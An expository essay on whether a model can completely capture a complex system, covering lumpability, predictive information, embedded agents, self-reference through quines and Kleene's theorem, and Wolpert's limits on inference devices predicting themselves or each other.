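# Can a model capture a complex system completely, and how can the gap be measured?

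## What would a complete model of a system be?

A model is a stand-in that people use to reason about some part of the world, which philosophers of science call the model's target system. Examples include the billiard-ball picture of a gas, the Lotka–Volterra equations for the numbers of predators and prey, and the small wooden car that engineers put in a wind tunnel. The wooden car has the shape of the real car but not its material. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, any scale model is faithful only in some respects.

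Some researchers argue that a modeller who is part of the system being modelled must always leave something out. Others assume that models leave things out and measure how much. Both approaches depend on what "complete" means, and at least four standards are in use. A model may count as complete if it records every detail of its target, if it is simpler than its target but still runs exactly in step with it, if it predicts the future as well as full knowledge of the present would, or if it suffices for a stated purpose. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, so the claim that no model is complete is neither true nor false until someone specifies a standard.

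### Systems, states and models

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) treats a system as a set of possible states and a rule for how each state leads to the next. A state is everything about the system at one moment that affects what it does next. For a pendulum, the angle of the string is not enough, because a bob at the lowest point may be moving left, moving right or hanging still. Angle and velocity together make a state. The rule may give each state a single successor, or it may involve chance and give each possible successor a probability. When chance is involved, a description of the present is missing part of the state if knowing the past improves a forecast that already uses the whole description. A process whose past adds nothing to such a forecast is called Markovian, and a Markov chain is a Markovian process that moves in discrete steps.

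A model here is a second system, or a description, whose states somebody reads as standing for states of the target. The definition includes this user because attempts to do without one run into problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) reviews attempts to define representation by likeness alone, or by isomorphism, a one-to-one matching of parts that preserves the relations between them. A pendulum and a certain electric circuit share a mathematical structure, but that doesn't make either a model of the other. Isomorphism also runs in both directions, whereas a photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane wing without the wing representing the photograph. The most serious problem is that if a model had to match its target, a wrong model would not be a model at all, yet Thomson's picture of the atom is a model that turned out to be wrong.

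The usual fix is to add a user who proposes that some match holds between the model and its target, a proposal that can be true or false. Whether something is a model is then a separate question from how much of its target it captures, and only the second question concerns completeness. The gap is what the target has and the model lacks, by some stated measure.

A model can fall short by omission or by distortion. A mechanical model of the planets that tracks only their positions omits everything else, but may be true about those positions. A model of an ice rink with no friction is false about the ice. The distinction matters when measuring the gap, because a count of what a model omits can be zero even when the model is wrong.

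### Recording every detail

In Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), a character describes a map on the scale of a mile to the mile. Nobody has ever unrolled it, because the farmers objected that it would shut out the sunlight, so people use the country itself as the map. A one-paragraph story that Jorge Luis Borges published in 1946 describes an empire whose cartographers make such a map and whose later generations let it rot.

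Both stories satirize the idea that a closer copy is always a better representation. To find a village on the full-size map, someone has to walk as far as the village itself. Neither story mentions that a map of any size shows the country as it was on the day of the survey and includes no rule for how it changes. Even a map that held every detail of the country's state that day would give no forecast.

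Zeigler (2019), in *Introduction to Iterative System Computational Foundations and DEVS*, also warns simulation engineers against assuming that detail makes a model right. A very detailed model can be badly wrong when some of its components work differently from the real ones. He describes successful modelling as valid simplification. Modellers rarely want full detail, but it is still a useful standard because it marks one end of the scale and is the subject of several impossibility arguments.

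### Simplify then run, or run then simplify

Simplifying a system usually means coarse-graining it, or treating many detailed states as one. The question is then whether a rule can describe how the simplified states change without referring to the detailed ones.

A clock that counts the hours from 0 to 23 and then starts again follows the rule "add one". A twelve-hour dial coarse-grains this clock by showing both 3 and 15 as 3. The dial has its own rule, "add one, and go from 11 back to 0". Running the full clock for an hour and then simplifying always gives the same reading as simplifying first and then running the dial for an hour. We could also coarse-grain the clock to "morning" and "afternoon". An hour after 3 it is still morning, but an hour after 11 it is afternoon, so "morning" has no single successor. No rule that uses only these two labels can therefore always predict the label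 an hour later.

In symbols, let $\phi$ be the detailed rule, $\pi$ the simplification and $\psi$ the rule of the simplified system. The model runs exactly in step with its target if, for every detailed state $x$,

$$\pi(\phi(x)) = \psi(\pi(x)).$$

This is the commuting condition, and a mapping that satisfies it is a homomorphism. Zeigler (1972) studied structure-preserving mappings of this kind for simulation in *Towards a formal theory of modeling and simulation*. Joslyn, Heylighen and Turchin (1992) built the condition into the definition of a model in *Model*, written for the cybernetics encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica. That seems too strict, for the reason already given about wrong models. The condition works better as a standard that a model may or may not meet.

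For systems that involve chance, the condition applies to probabilities, and mathematicians call it lumpability. The detailed states that the model groups together must all have the same probability of moving into each of the other groups. Atay and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook Markov chain for the weather in the Land of Oz. A sunny day is followed by rain or snow with equal probability. After either rain or snow, the chance of sun is 1/4. Because that chance is the same for both, rain and snow can be lumped together as "bad weather". This gives an exact two-state model in which bad weather always follows a sunny day, and a sunny day follows bad weather with probability 1/4. Lumping sun with snow fails, because rain follows sun with probability 1/2 but follows snow with probability 1/4.

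*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sets out Kemeny and Snell's theorem that the lumped process is Markovian from every starting distribution if and only if the lumping meets this condition. When the condition fails, then for at least some starting distributions the simplified state is no longer a full state, because its history contains information about the details that the model dropped.

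*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that choosing a way to simplify the states does not guarantee that the condition holds. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) makes the stronger claim that, for any given coarse-graining, the chains that satisfy the condition exactly are a null set, so a chain with randomly drawn transition probabilities has zero probability of being one of them. But real systems are not random draws, and many have symmetries. Atay and colleagues prove that the lumping is exact whenever the detailed rule stays the same under swaps of states within the groups.

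Their example is a population of agents who imitate one another's opinions or sometimes do the opposite. With 100 agents and two opinions, there are $2^{100}$ detailed states. If every agent is equally likely to meet every other, the number of agents who hold one of the opinions is enough for an exact model. If the population is split into two communities of 50 with weaker ties between them, an exact model needs a separate count for each community, which gives 2,601 states.

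This is the place to say what "complex" adds, because the word has no agreed meaning. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard definition and lists some core characteristics. Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, divide the features into conditions (many elements and interactions, disorder, feedback, openness to the surroundings) and products of those conditions, such as nonlinearity, memory and adaptive behaviour. They also argue that no single number can measure complexity as a whole. For the question of completeness only some of these features count:

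- Many parts make the full state long to write down.
- Feedback means that a part which the model omits goes on to affect the parts which it keeps.
- Openness leaves influences outside the target system, and from inside they look like chance.
- Adaptation can change the rule itself, so whatever drives that change has to go into the state.
- Nonlinearity breaks the most popular simplification, the average.

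Applying a rule to the average of a system's parts can give a different result from applying it to each part and then averaging. Suppose the rule squares each value. Two parts at 1 and 3 have an average of 2, whose square is 4, but the average of their squares, 1 and 9, is 5. Atay and colleagues find that widely used models of brain tissue replace the average response of many neurons with the response to their average voltage, which is generally wrong when the response is nonlinear.

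A model may fail the commuting condition by only a small amount. *World model*, a short overview from the field of agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents), says that even homomorphism is usually too strict a definition of an agent's model of its world, and that the definition needs an error parameter. One candidate, in Atay and colleagues, is the largest distance between $\pi(\phi(x))$ and $\psi(\pi(x))$ over the states of interest, which is zero when the commuting condition holds exactly for those states.

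### Prediction, and a small weather example

Running in step constrains only the simplified states. A different requirement is that the model predict the whole target as well as someone who knew everything about the present could. Stating this precisely takes some information theory and an example small enough to check by hand.

Suppose each day's weather has only two features. Feature A is warm or cold, each equally often, and it stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. Feature B is wet or dry, and a fair coin toss decides it each morning, independently of A and of the past. The state of the weather is the pair (A, B).

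Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

The four combinations of A and B are equally likely, so today's state has an entropy of 2 bits. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one variable, on average, once another is known:

$$H(X \mid Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(x \mid y).$$

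Let $X_t$ be today's state and $X_{t+1}$ tomorrow's. Someone who knows today's state completely is still wholly uncertain about tomorrow's B, which costs 1 bit. About tomorrow's A the uncertainty is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469$ bits. That makes 1.469 bits in total, and no forecaster can get below it with knowledge of the present, because the rest is chance. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

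$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Today's state therefore carries $2 - 1.469 = 0.531$ bits about tomorrow's.

A model with one bit of storage that stores A holds 1 of the 2 bits of today's state, so it misses half of the full detail. But it leaves 1.469 bits of uncertainty about tomorrow, the same as full knowledge of today's state would leave, because today's B doesn't affect anything that happens later. The gap is therefore zero if completeness is measured by prediction.

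Whether a model is complete depends on what it stores, as a comparison of four models shows. The last one stores only whether the day is both warm and wet.

| The model stores | Bits of today's state it holds | Meets the commuting condition | Bits of uncertainty left about tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | yes | 1.469 |
| A | 1 | yes | 1.469 |
| B | 1 | yes | 2 |
| "warm and wet" or not | 0.811 | no | 1.828 |

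The model that stores B meets the commuting condition but is useless for forecasting. It has an exact rule of its own ("toss a coin") and stays in step with its target forever. The "warm and wet" model has no exact rule because it groups cold days, which have a 5% chance of being followed by a warm, wet day, with warm, dry days, which have a 45% chance. It still forecasts better than the model that stores B.

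Full prediction implies the commuting condition, but not the reverse. If today's full state adds nothing to a summary's forecast of tomorrow's full state, it also adds nothing to the forecast of tomorrow's summary, because that summary is only a part of tomorrow's full state.

In general, the predictive standard requires the model's state $M_t$ to carry as much information about the future as the target's own state does, so that $I(M_t; X_{t+1}) = I(X_t; X_{t+1})$. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use the coarsest summary of a process's past that keeps full predictive power. The values of this summary are called causal states. They also ask what a forecaster needs to track to predict only one aspect of the system, which may not be that aspect itself. For example, someone forecasting whether tomorrow will be warm and wet does best by tracking A, and knowing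 whether today was wet doesn't help.

All these quantities describe averages over a source of data. They give no meaning to the complexity of one particular record, say the weather diary of one particular year. For that there is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where $U$ is a fixed universal computer and $|p|$ the length of program $p$ in bits. A different choice of computer changes the value by at most a constant. A diary of 1,000 days that alternated strictly between warm and cold would have a very short program. A diary of B for 1,000 days will almost certainly have none much shorter than 1,000 bits, because there are too few short programs to go round: fewer than one string in a thousand allows a saving of more than ten bits. A diary of A falls in between, at roughly 470 bits on average, since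 a program can exploit the fact that A seldom changes.

### Sufficing for a purpose

Zeigler defines a model's validity relative to an experimental frame, which specifies the conditions under which people observe the system and reflects what they want the model for. A modeller who studies how lightning starts forest fires, for example, might choose to observe only lightning, rain, wind and smoke. A model is valid in that frame if its values for those variables match the forest's within an agreed tolerance. Depending on the study, Zeigler may require the model only to reproduce the behaviour that the frame covers, to predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen, or to go through the same steps as the system, component by component. A simplified model can be as valid as a far more detailed one in one frame, but fail in another where the detailed model is still valid.

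This standard is not always easier to meet than the others, as the weather example shows. A farmer who wants to know whether tomorrow will be warm needs only A, and will be right nine days in ten. An insurer who pays out for wet days needs today's B, so a model that stores only A is useless to the insurer, even though its forecasts are as good as forecasts can be. For a farmer who needs to be right about warmth nineteen days in twenty, even a model that stores both features and the correct rule is not good enough.

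## Can a part of the world hold a complete model of the whole?

An economist who models an economy also spends money in it, and anyone who set out to model the whole world would have to include themselves. Researchers call an agent that is physically part of the world it models an embedded agent. A short argument appears to show that no embedded agent can record every detail of its world. It has three premises:

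1. The agent is part of the world.
2. A part has fewer possible states than the whole.
3. A complete model needs a different state for each state of its target.

Suppose that the world consists of 12 switches, each either on or off, and that ten of them make up the agent. The world then has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible states and the agent has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The agent can tell apart at most 1,024 states of the world, so on average each of its own states has to stand for four of the world's. If all the world's states are equally likely, the world's state $X$ has an entropy of 12 bits. The agent's state $M$ can carry at most 10 of them, which leaves

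$$H(X \mid M) = H(X) - I(X;M) \ge 12 - 10 = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

An agent lacks more information if it needs some of its switches for other work, such as deciding what to do. If it can use only six switches for its model, it lacks at least 6 bits.

When all 4,096 states in the example are equally likely, the two switches outside the agent are independent of the ten inside. The agent's 10 bits therefore carry no information about its surroundings, which account for the 2 missing bits. An agent can know something about its surroundings only if some combinations of inside and outside states are more likely than others. In that case, the world's entropy is below 12 bits, and the agent may lack fewer than 2.

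### A model that has to include the modeller

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of her world, so to model it in every detail she would have to model herself in every detail. That model would have to be as big as she is, so it couldn't fit inside her head.

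Emmy's model is one of the details of Emmy, so her model of herself must contain a model of that model, which must contain another, and so on. If each model in this regress takes up some room, a finite head runs out of room.

The count of states and the regress are separate arguments, so a counterexample to one may not refute the other. The count applies even to an agent that has no model of itself. The regress concerns how a description can contain itself, and would be a problem even for an agent with ample capacity.

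### Heylighen's six reasons

*The Principle of Incomplete Knowledge* (Heylighen, 1993) makes the broader claim that the model in any control system is necessarily incomplete. A control system is anything that acts to keep conditions within bounds, such as a thermostat, an animal or a government. Heylighen gives six reasons in a single paragraph, and some are much stronger than others.

Physics offers two reasons why a part of the world might be unable to hold a complete model of the whole. The first is Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which prevents anyone from measuring a particle's exact position and exact momentum together. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, however, the particle doesn't have both at once, so a model without them omits nothing that the particle has. The finite speed of light is a better reason, because information is out of date by the time it arrives. Sunlight,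 for example, shows the Sun as it was about eight minutes ago. Someone who knows the relevant laws can estimate the Sun's present state from that light, but has to guess what has reached the Sun from elsewhere in the meantime.

Two more arguments concern the people or organisms that do the modelling. The first is Herbert Simon's principle of bounded rationality, which says that real decision-makers never have all the information they need to make the best decision. This describes people fairly, but it doesn't prove that every possible modeller has the same limit. Heylighen also holds that models arise by blind variation, in which changes are tried without foresight and the ones that work are kept. He doesn't expect this process to produce a complete representation of an infinitely complex environment. That is a reason for low expectations, but it doesn't prove that a complete model is impossible,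 and it relies on the assumption that the environment is infinitely complex.

Heylighen's weakest reason, at least as he words it, is that a system cannot represent itself completely. He takes this from Lars Löfgren's principle of the partiality of self-reference, which he describes as a generalization of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic, whose axioms a computer could list, must leave some sentences neither proved nor disproved. This limit on what a theory can prove does not by itself imply a limit on what a system can store about itself, and some computer programs contain their own full text.

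The remaining reason is about time. Heylighen argues that a model must be simpler than its target, because otherwise it would take as long to run as the real world and nobody could use it to anticipate anything. This is a strong point for a controller, since a flood forecast that is ready only after the flood protects nobody. But a model can run faster than its target without leaving anything out. To find what a 24-hour clock will show a million hours after midnight, we can divide a million by 24 and take the remainder, which is 16. This gives the exact answer with one division instead of a million steps. Even without a shortcut, an exact model of a slow system can run on a fast computer. It is much harder to see how a computer could model a world that includes the computer itself faster than that world runs.

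CNRS's *Incompleteness irreducibility*, a page from a French research project on Bayesian programming, also argues that no amount of added detail will make a model complete. One of its arguments is that a model is useful only if it is much simpler than the phenomenon. This makes useful models incomplete by definition, but leaves open whether the world would allow a complete one. Another argument is that every particle interacts with every other, so a full description of even the simplest phenomenon would need the entire universe. This is too sweeping as physics, because the nuclear forces have a very short range, but gravity alone is enough to support the argument. It also extends the containment argument, because if a complete model of a pond has to cover the whole universe, then someone standing well outside the pond is still inside the system they need to model.

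### Worlds with few states or short laws

A complete model needs a different state only for each state of its target that actually occurs, not for every possible state. If the two switches outside the agent always match two of the switches inside it, only 1,024 of the 4,096 combinations ever occur, and the agent's ten switches determine the positions of all 12. The gap is then zero, even though the agent is smaller than the world.

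A world may also pass through a great many states and still have a short description. In a deterministic world the state $x_t$ after $t$ steps follows from the law, the starting state $x_0$ and the number of steps. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, and ignoring a small overhead for joining the pieces together,

$$K(x_t) \lesssim K(\text{law}) + K(x_0) + \log_2 t.$$

The same bound holds for the whole history up to step $t$. Suppose the 12 switches represent a binary number, and the world adds one at every step, returning to 0 after 4,095. A written record of the first million steps would take 12 million bits, but a program of a few lines can print all of it.

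Now suppose the agent is the ten switches that hold the last ten binary digits. They count from 0 to 1,023 and start again, whatever the other two switches are doing, so the agent meets the commuting condition and stays exactly in step with its world forever. But the agent completes four cycles for each cycle of the world and passes through the same states every time, so it lacks the 2 bits needed to identify which of the four it is in, as the original count requires. Giving the agent the law would not help, because it has nowhere to store the cycle's number. A short law makes a world's history easy to describe, but an agent may still be unable to determine where in that history it is.

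### A map of England in England

Lewis Carroll's full-size map would have covered the country. The American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a smaller one in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, an essay he published with his Gifford Lectures in 1899. Somebody levels a piece of ground in England and draws a perfectly exact map of England on it. The map is one of the markings on the surface of England, so it must include a copy of itself. That copy must contain another, and so on without end, with the maps shrinking toward a single point.

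Royce does not conclude from this regress that the map is a contradiction. A last map in the series would show that the mapmaker had failed, but if the series has no last map, nothing is missing. He connects this with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of infinity, by which a system is infinite if its elements match one-to-one with those of a proper part of itself (a part that isn't the whole). The whole numbers, for example, match the even numbers (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on), but a finite system can't match a proper part of itself in this way.

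The premise that a part has fewer states than the whole is true of finite systems but can be false of infinite ones. Royce admits that nobody could build his map of England and that it would need infinitely divisible ground. England is about 600 kilometres long, so a map at a scale of 1 to 1,000 would be 600 metres long, the map inside it 60 centimetres and the next one 0.6 millimetres. The fifth map would be only a few atoms long, and the sixth would be smaller than an atom, so real ground could not hold it. An infinite world makes the mismatch worse for a finite agent, because the agent still has a limited number of states while the world does not.

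Royce's England also doesn't change while the mapmaker works. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a map can include itself if the territory stays the same. They see a different problem when the world changes in response to the map. For example, a construction crew might look at a map of its unfinished road and then build the road somewhere else.

### Programs that contain their own text

The regress assumes that a complete self-description must contain a second description, which contains a third. It need not, as this instruction shows:

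> Write out the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction produces an exact copy of it. The instruction contains one quotation, with no other quotation inside it. The same words appear twice, once as an order to carry out and once as text to copy, so self-description doubles the length instead of making it grow forever. A computer program that prints its own text in this way is called a quine.

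The general result is Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem of 1938. Let $f$ be any computable procedure that turns each program into another program. The theorem guarantees that there is a program $e$ which behaves exactly as $f(e)$ does:

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)},$$

where $\varphi_e$ is the function that program $e$ computes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the quine by letting $f$ turn any text into a program that prints that text. If $f$ turns a description into a procedure for building the machine described, the theorem yields John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine.

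Von Neumann designed his self-copying machine for a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. One part of the machine builds whatever a description specifies, and another part copies descriptions. Given a description of itself, the machine builds a new machine from it and gives the new machine a copy of the description. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, recalls that this design refuted earlier arguments that no physical system could copy itself without destroying itself. He considers von Neumann's proof essentially identical to Kleene's.

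*Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) gives a practical explanation of how a program can use its own full text. The interpreter that runs the program already has access to the text, so a command to copy it into a variable is harmless. The paper uses this idea to design square tiles with coloured edges that simulate themselves, which means that large blocks of the tiles fit together just as single tiles do. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses the same technique and points out that there is no chicken-and-egg paradox, since the programmer can write instructions that use the full text before knowing what it will be.

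Elsewhere in their survey, Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which the programs of an agent and its universe use quines to refer to each other. The regress therefore doesn't rule out complete self-description. But a quine holds a complete copy of its text, which stays the same while it runs, and not of its memory contents, which change from step to step.

A participant in an online discussion of embedded agents used quines to question the word "smaller". Two programs can behave identically even if one is far longer. Suppose a plain agent program is 1,000 characters long and the program for a world containing it is 1,500. A 3,000-character agent could behave exactly like the plain one while carrying the 1,500-character world program inside it. If this agent replaces the plain one, the world behaves just as before. The agent then contains an exact description of how its world behaves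 and is twice as long as that description.

The objection holds for descriptions of behaviour. However, the stored program would not count as a record of every detail, because it leaves out how the long agent differs internally from the plain one. The objection also does not affect the count of states, because every switch in an agent is also a switch in the world.

### A universe that simulates itself

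*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) treats recursion as one of several constraints that prevent exact simulation of our universe from within, because the simulated universe would contain simulators of its own, and so on. Wolpert disagrees and offers a proof that a universe can contain a computer that simulates that whole universe, including the computer itself. The proof assumes that a program can calculate how the universe evolves and that the universe contains a computer able to run any program. Wolpert doesn't claim that either assumption is true of our universe.

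It looks as though the two cannot both hold. The computer would have to simulate itself while also simulating everything else, and so would have to be more powerful than itself. Wolpert answers with Kleene's theorem. Let $g(\Delta t, w_0, n)$ be the state of the whole universe after a time $\Delta t$ if the surroundings start in state $w_0$ and the computer starts with program $n$. For any fixed $\Delta t$, the theorem supplies a program $n^*$ whose output $T^{n^*}$ satisfies

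$$T^{n^*}(w_0) = g(\Delta t, w_0, n^*)$$

for every starting state of the surroundings. Someone who loads this program and feeds in $w_0$ will eventually get a complete description of the universe at time $\Delta t$, including the state of the computer at that time.

Wolpert also proves that the computer always finishes later than the moment it describes. Suppose that it had finished by then. (His definition requires it to stop and keep its result, so finishing early is no better than finishing on time.) At time $\Delta t$ the memory $n$ would hold a description of the whole universe at $\Delta t$, which consists of the state $w$ of the surroundings and the state of that very memory:

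$$n = \langle w, n \rangle.$$

But the code for $w$ and $n$ together is longer than $n$, so no finite memory satisfies the equation. This proves Heylighen's point about time, at least for a model that records everything. A computer can produce a complete description of its own universe, but only as it was at an earlier moment.

Some ways of meeting Wolpert's definition are rather trivial, as he acknowledges. A laptop could read in the state of its surroundings and then only count until $\Delta t$. Its own state at that moment is easy to write down because it has only been counting, and it can calculate the state of its surroundings at that moment afterwards, however long that takes. If the laptop instead calculates throughout, it gets complete descriptions of only some moments.

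Wolpert's proof also relies on the assumption that the surroundings are finite while the computer's memory can grow without limit. The containment argument requires the part to have fewer possible states than the whole. Wolpert's computer doesn't meet that premise, and neither does Royce's map. Neither the recursion theorem nor extra time helps a computer whose memory is fixed and smaller than its surroundings. If the surroundings could have been in any of their states at the moment in question, the computer has too few states to distinguish them all.

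### Knowing the laws without knowing the state

A one-litre bottle of air at room temperature contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules. Recording only which half of the bottle each molecule is in would take one bit per molecule, enough to fill about three billion one-terabyte disks, and the record would be out of date immediately. An agent with less memory cannot track the air even at this crude level. But the laws that govern the molecules fit in a book, and the containment argument does not rule out the agent knowing them.

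Demski and Garrabrant write that, depending on the definitions, an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. The agent would then be uncertain about what follows from its own beliefs, which they call logical uncertainty.

Such an agent has trouble learning by Bayes' rule, which raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis according to how well it predicted what happened. If the agent cannot work out what the true laws predict, it doesn't know how much to change their probability. Most of the theory that Demski and Garrabrant review avoids this problem by making the agent larger than its world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI. The theory also tends to assume realizability,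 meaning that the agent gives the true world some probability from the start.

Without realizability, a Bayesian agent still has one guarantee, which limits how much worse its forecasts can be than those of any hypothesis it considers. Suppose that a forecast's loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what then happened. If the agent gives some hypothesis a starting probability of 1/1,024, its total loss will exceed that hypothesis's by at most $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits, however long it goes on forecasting. This is true even if every hypothesis the agent considers is false. But the guarantee covers only forecasts. Without realizability, the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify what causes what.

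An agent that cannot track the details also needs models of larger things, such as tables and chairs. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of part of the same survey, notes that models at different levels can contradict one another and that standard probability theory has no good account of how to move between them. The litre of air is an unusually easy case. For most purposes, pressure, volume and temperature can replace a description of its $10^{22}$ molecules, and physicists can derive the relation between these quantities from how the molecules move.

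## Can a predictor inside the world predict everything, including another predictor?

Most uses of a model do not require a record of everything. A forecaster answers one question at a time, and an agent far too small to store the state of the world might still be able to answer any single question about it. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now called Laplace's demon, that knows every force in nature and the position of everything at one moment. If it could also do the necessary calculations, it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace did not say whether the demon is inside the universe. A demon outside has no effect on what it predicts, but one inside is an embedded agent and has to predict itself too.

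### Early arguments about self-prediction

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world governed by classical mechanics, a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future states. One of his reasons was that a machine changes when it takes in information about itself, so the information is immediately out of date. In 1960, Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, made a related argument about people. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of a woman's brain that she will choose tea. If she hears this prediction and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist used, and the prediction may fail.

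Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, criticises this earlier work as informal. He finds some of the statements in Popper's later book *The Open Universe* formally meaningless. He also thinks that control engineering refutes MacKay's claim that a prediction cannot allow for the effect of hearing it. To see how a prediction might do so, suppose that election turnout is always 30 per cent plus half the figure a newspaper forecasts. If the newspaper forecasts 60 per cent, turnout will be 60 per cent, and the forecast will be right even though everyone has read it.

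But no announced forecast can come true for a contrary child who has to choose between two doors. If someone tells her that she will take the left door, she takes the right one, and vice versa. A forecaster can allow for the effect of announcing a prediction only if at least one prediction would still come true after being announced. Wolpert's theorems rely on cases like the child's, where no prediction would come true once announced.

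In 1995, Thomas Breuer proved a more exact result about measurement rather than prediction. He showed that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. Suppose two states of the 12-switch world differ only in one of the two switches outside the agent. To identify either state, the agent's ten switches must settle into a pattern that represents it, and this must be the pattern they actually have in that state. But the ten switches have the same pattern in both states, so one pattern would have to represent two different states.

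Breuer's argument doesn't depend on counting states, so it also covers an observer with infinitely many states. Like the counting argument, it applies only to states that can occur. It is also limited to the present, so it doesn't settle whether an observer could later find out what state the whole system had been in.

### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert wanted a single definition to cover observation, prediction and memory, whatever the laws of physics are. He starts from the set $U$ of all possible histories of the universe. Each history $u$ fixes everything that happens from beginning to end, including what every scientist asks and answers. Anything someone might want to know, such as whether the sky is clear at noon, is therefore a function $\Gamma$ that gives a value for each history. Wolpert considers only functions with at least two possible values.

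An inference device consists of two more functions on the same set of histories. The setup function $X$ gives the device's setting, which includes how the apparatus is configured, its data and program, and the question it is meant to answer. The conclusion function $Y$ gives the device's answer, $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Because the device can answer only yes or no, a quantity with many possible values has to be split into questions of the form "Does it have this value?" Wolpert calls each of these a probe. For a value $\gamma$, the probe is

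$$f_\gamma(\Gamma(u)) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \Gamma(u)=\gamma,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The device weakly infers $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$, it has some setting $x$ for which

$$Y(u) = f_\gamma(\Gamma(u)) \quad \text{in every history } u \text{ with } X(u)=x.$$

In other words, whichever value someone asks about, there is a way to set up the device that guarantees a correct answer.

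Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a minimal example with only three possible histories. With weather in place of his numbers, it looks like this:

| History | Question that the device is set to answer | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be clear? | yes | clear |
| b | Will it be cloudy? | no | clear |
| c | Will it be clear? | no | cloudy |

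The device is right in all three histories and has a setting for each question, so it weakly infers the state of the sky. Histories a and c have the same setting but different answers. That is normal for an observation, because setting up a telescope doesn't determine what it will show.

### Every device has a question it cannot be sure to answer

Let the quantity $\Gamma$ be the device's own answer, $Y$. It has two probes, "Is the answer yes?" and "Is the answer no?" To infer $Y$, the device would need a setting that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is the answer no?" In every history with that setting, we would have

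$$Y(u) = -Y(u).$$

But $Y$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, and neither number equals its own negative. Therefore no device weakly infers its own answer.

The same problem arises with a question about the future. Suppose that a computer in a deterministic, classical universe displays its answer at eleven o'clock. Let $H$ be the set of all states at noon that evolve from states at eleven in which the display shows "yes". Before eleven, someone asks the computer whether the universe will be outside $H$ at noon. If the display shows "yes", the universe will be inside $H$, so the answer is wrong. If it shows "no", the universe will be outside $H$, because in classical mechanics two different states never evolve into the same one, so the answer is also wrong.

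Greater computing power doesn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how the device arrives at its answer. A computer with unlimited time, or one that could solve problems no ordinary computer can, would still have to display "yes" or "no". Even having the correct answer in memory wouldn't help. Suppose the computer must display at eleven whether a lamp will light at noon, and the lamp lights if and only if the display shows "no". If the display shows "no", a stored sentence saying "The lamp will light" is true, but the computer can't give that answer, because displaying "yes" would keep the lamp off. A complete description of itself, of the kind that quines make possible, wouldn't help either.

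The theorem holds whether or not the universe is deterministic, because the proof considers one history at a time. A deterministic universe has one possible history for each starting state and a universe with chance has many, but an answer can't be its own opposite in any of them. The theorem also doesn't depend on chaos, which makes real forecasting hard because small errors in measuring the present grow quickly. It holds even in a universe with a handful of states and no measurement errors. The definition doesn't mention time, so the answer may even come after the event, and observation devices and memories fail in the same way as predictors.

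The theorem shows that each device has a question it cannot answer, but another device may be able to answer that question. As long as the universe has more than two possible histories, then for any given quantity, some possible device can infer it. A second demon might therefore be able to answer the question that defeats Laplace's demon. But a team of demons, with an overseer who passes each question to the right one, still could not answer everything. Wolpert points out that the whole team is itself a device, so it also fails on a question about its own answer.

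### Two devices that predict each other

In mutual modelling, each device tries to infer the other's answer. Suppose Alice has to say whether Bob's answer will be "yes", while Bob has to say whether Alice's answer will be "no". Alice is right if their answers match and Bob is right if they differ, so exactly one of them is right whatever they answer.

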